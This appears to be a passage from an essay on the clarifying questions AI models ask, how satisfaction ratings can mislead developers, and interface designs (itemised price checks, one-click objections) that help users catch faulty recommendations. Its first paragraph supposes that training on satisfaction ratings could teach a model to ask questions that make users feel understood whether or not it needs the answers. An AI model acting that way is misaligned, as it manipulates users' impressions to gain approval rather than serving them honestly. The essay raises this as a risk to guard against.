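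People's ratings can depend on how text appears on the screen. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the same stored answers won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters who rejected the instant version called it less complete and more often incorrect, although the words were identical. Being asked what they want seems at least as likely to affect how people judge an answer. A developer who trains a model on satisfaction ratings could therefore teach it to ask questions that make users feel understood, whether or not it needs the answers.

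Satisfaction ratings reveal some bad questions. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, found that good clarifying questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while mediocre and poor ones did harm. But a developer also needs to know what the answers contributed. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2024), each user saw two documents side by side, one written with the help of their answers and one without. This is a better comparison, though users may favour the document in which they recognise their own words. To measure how carefully users check results, the developer should also plant faults in tests with volunteers and record how often they accept correct and faulty results.

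### Helping users notice faults

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had a list of their requirements beside the chat, but those who had answered questions still accepted 52% of faulty recommendations. Both groups had the list, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, but it evidently wasn't enough. A more useful list would put the relevant fact next to each requirement, such as "Limit: $360. Price with fees: $384," so that the user doesn't have to find two numbers in a paragraph and add them up. Nobody seems to have tested this after clarifying questions. A row of green ticks would be riskier, because it could strengthen the feeling that the assistant has taken care of everything.

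The assistant could also make people stop and think before they accept. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such interventions reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, although people rated the interventions less favourably. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people made decisions about meals for managing diabetes, 18 with each of six kinds of support. Seeing the AI's confidence level improved their accuracy. Questions that prompted them to reflect on its suggestion had no significant effect, possibly because they demanded too much effort. The groups were small, so this difference could easily change in a repeat of the study. If the assistant does ask something before payment, "This is $24 over your limit. Book it anyway?" gives the parent more useful information than "Have you checked everything?"

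It's better still if the parent never sees the hotel that is over the limit. Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants check their own work more thoroughly in the areas they asked about, since users are less likely to catch faults there. They didn't test this recommendation, but a program can easily add $45 to $339 and compare the total with $360. The program can't check a requirement that the user never mentioned or that the assistant misunderstood, so the user still needs a chance to object.

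Objecting should also take little effort. In the experiment, people could accept a recommendation with a single choice, but to change it they had to mark the paragraph and write a request. Of those who later said they had noticed a fault, 24% had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. Some may not have minded, and others may have remembered noticing more than they did. But a parent who sees that the hotel is too expensive and still has bags to pack would probably be more likely to object if there were a "Find one under $360" button beside the price.
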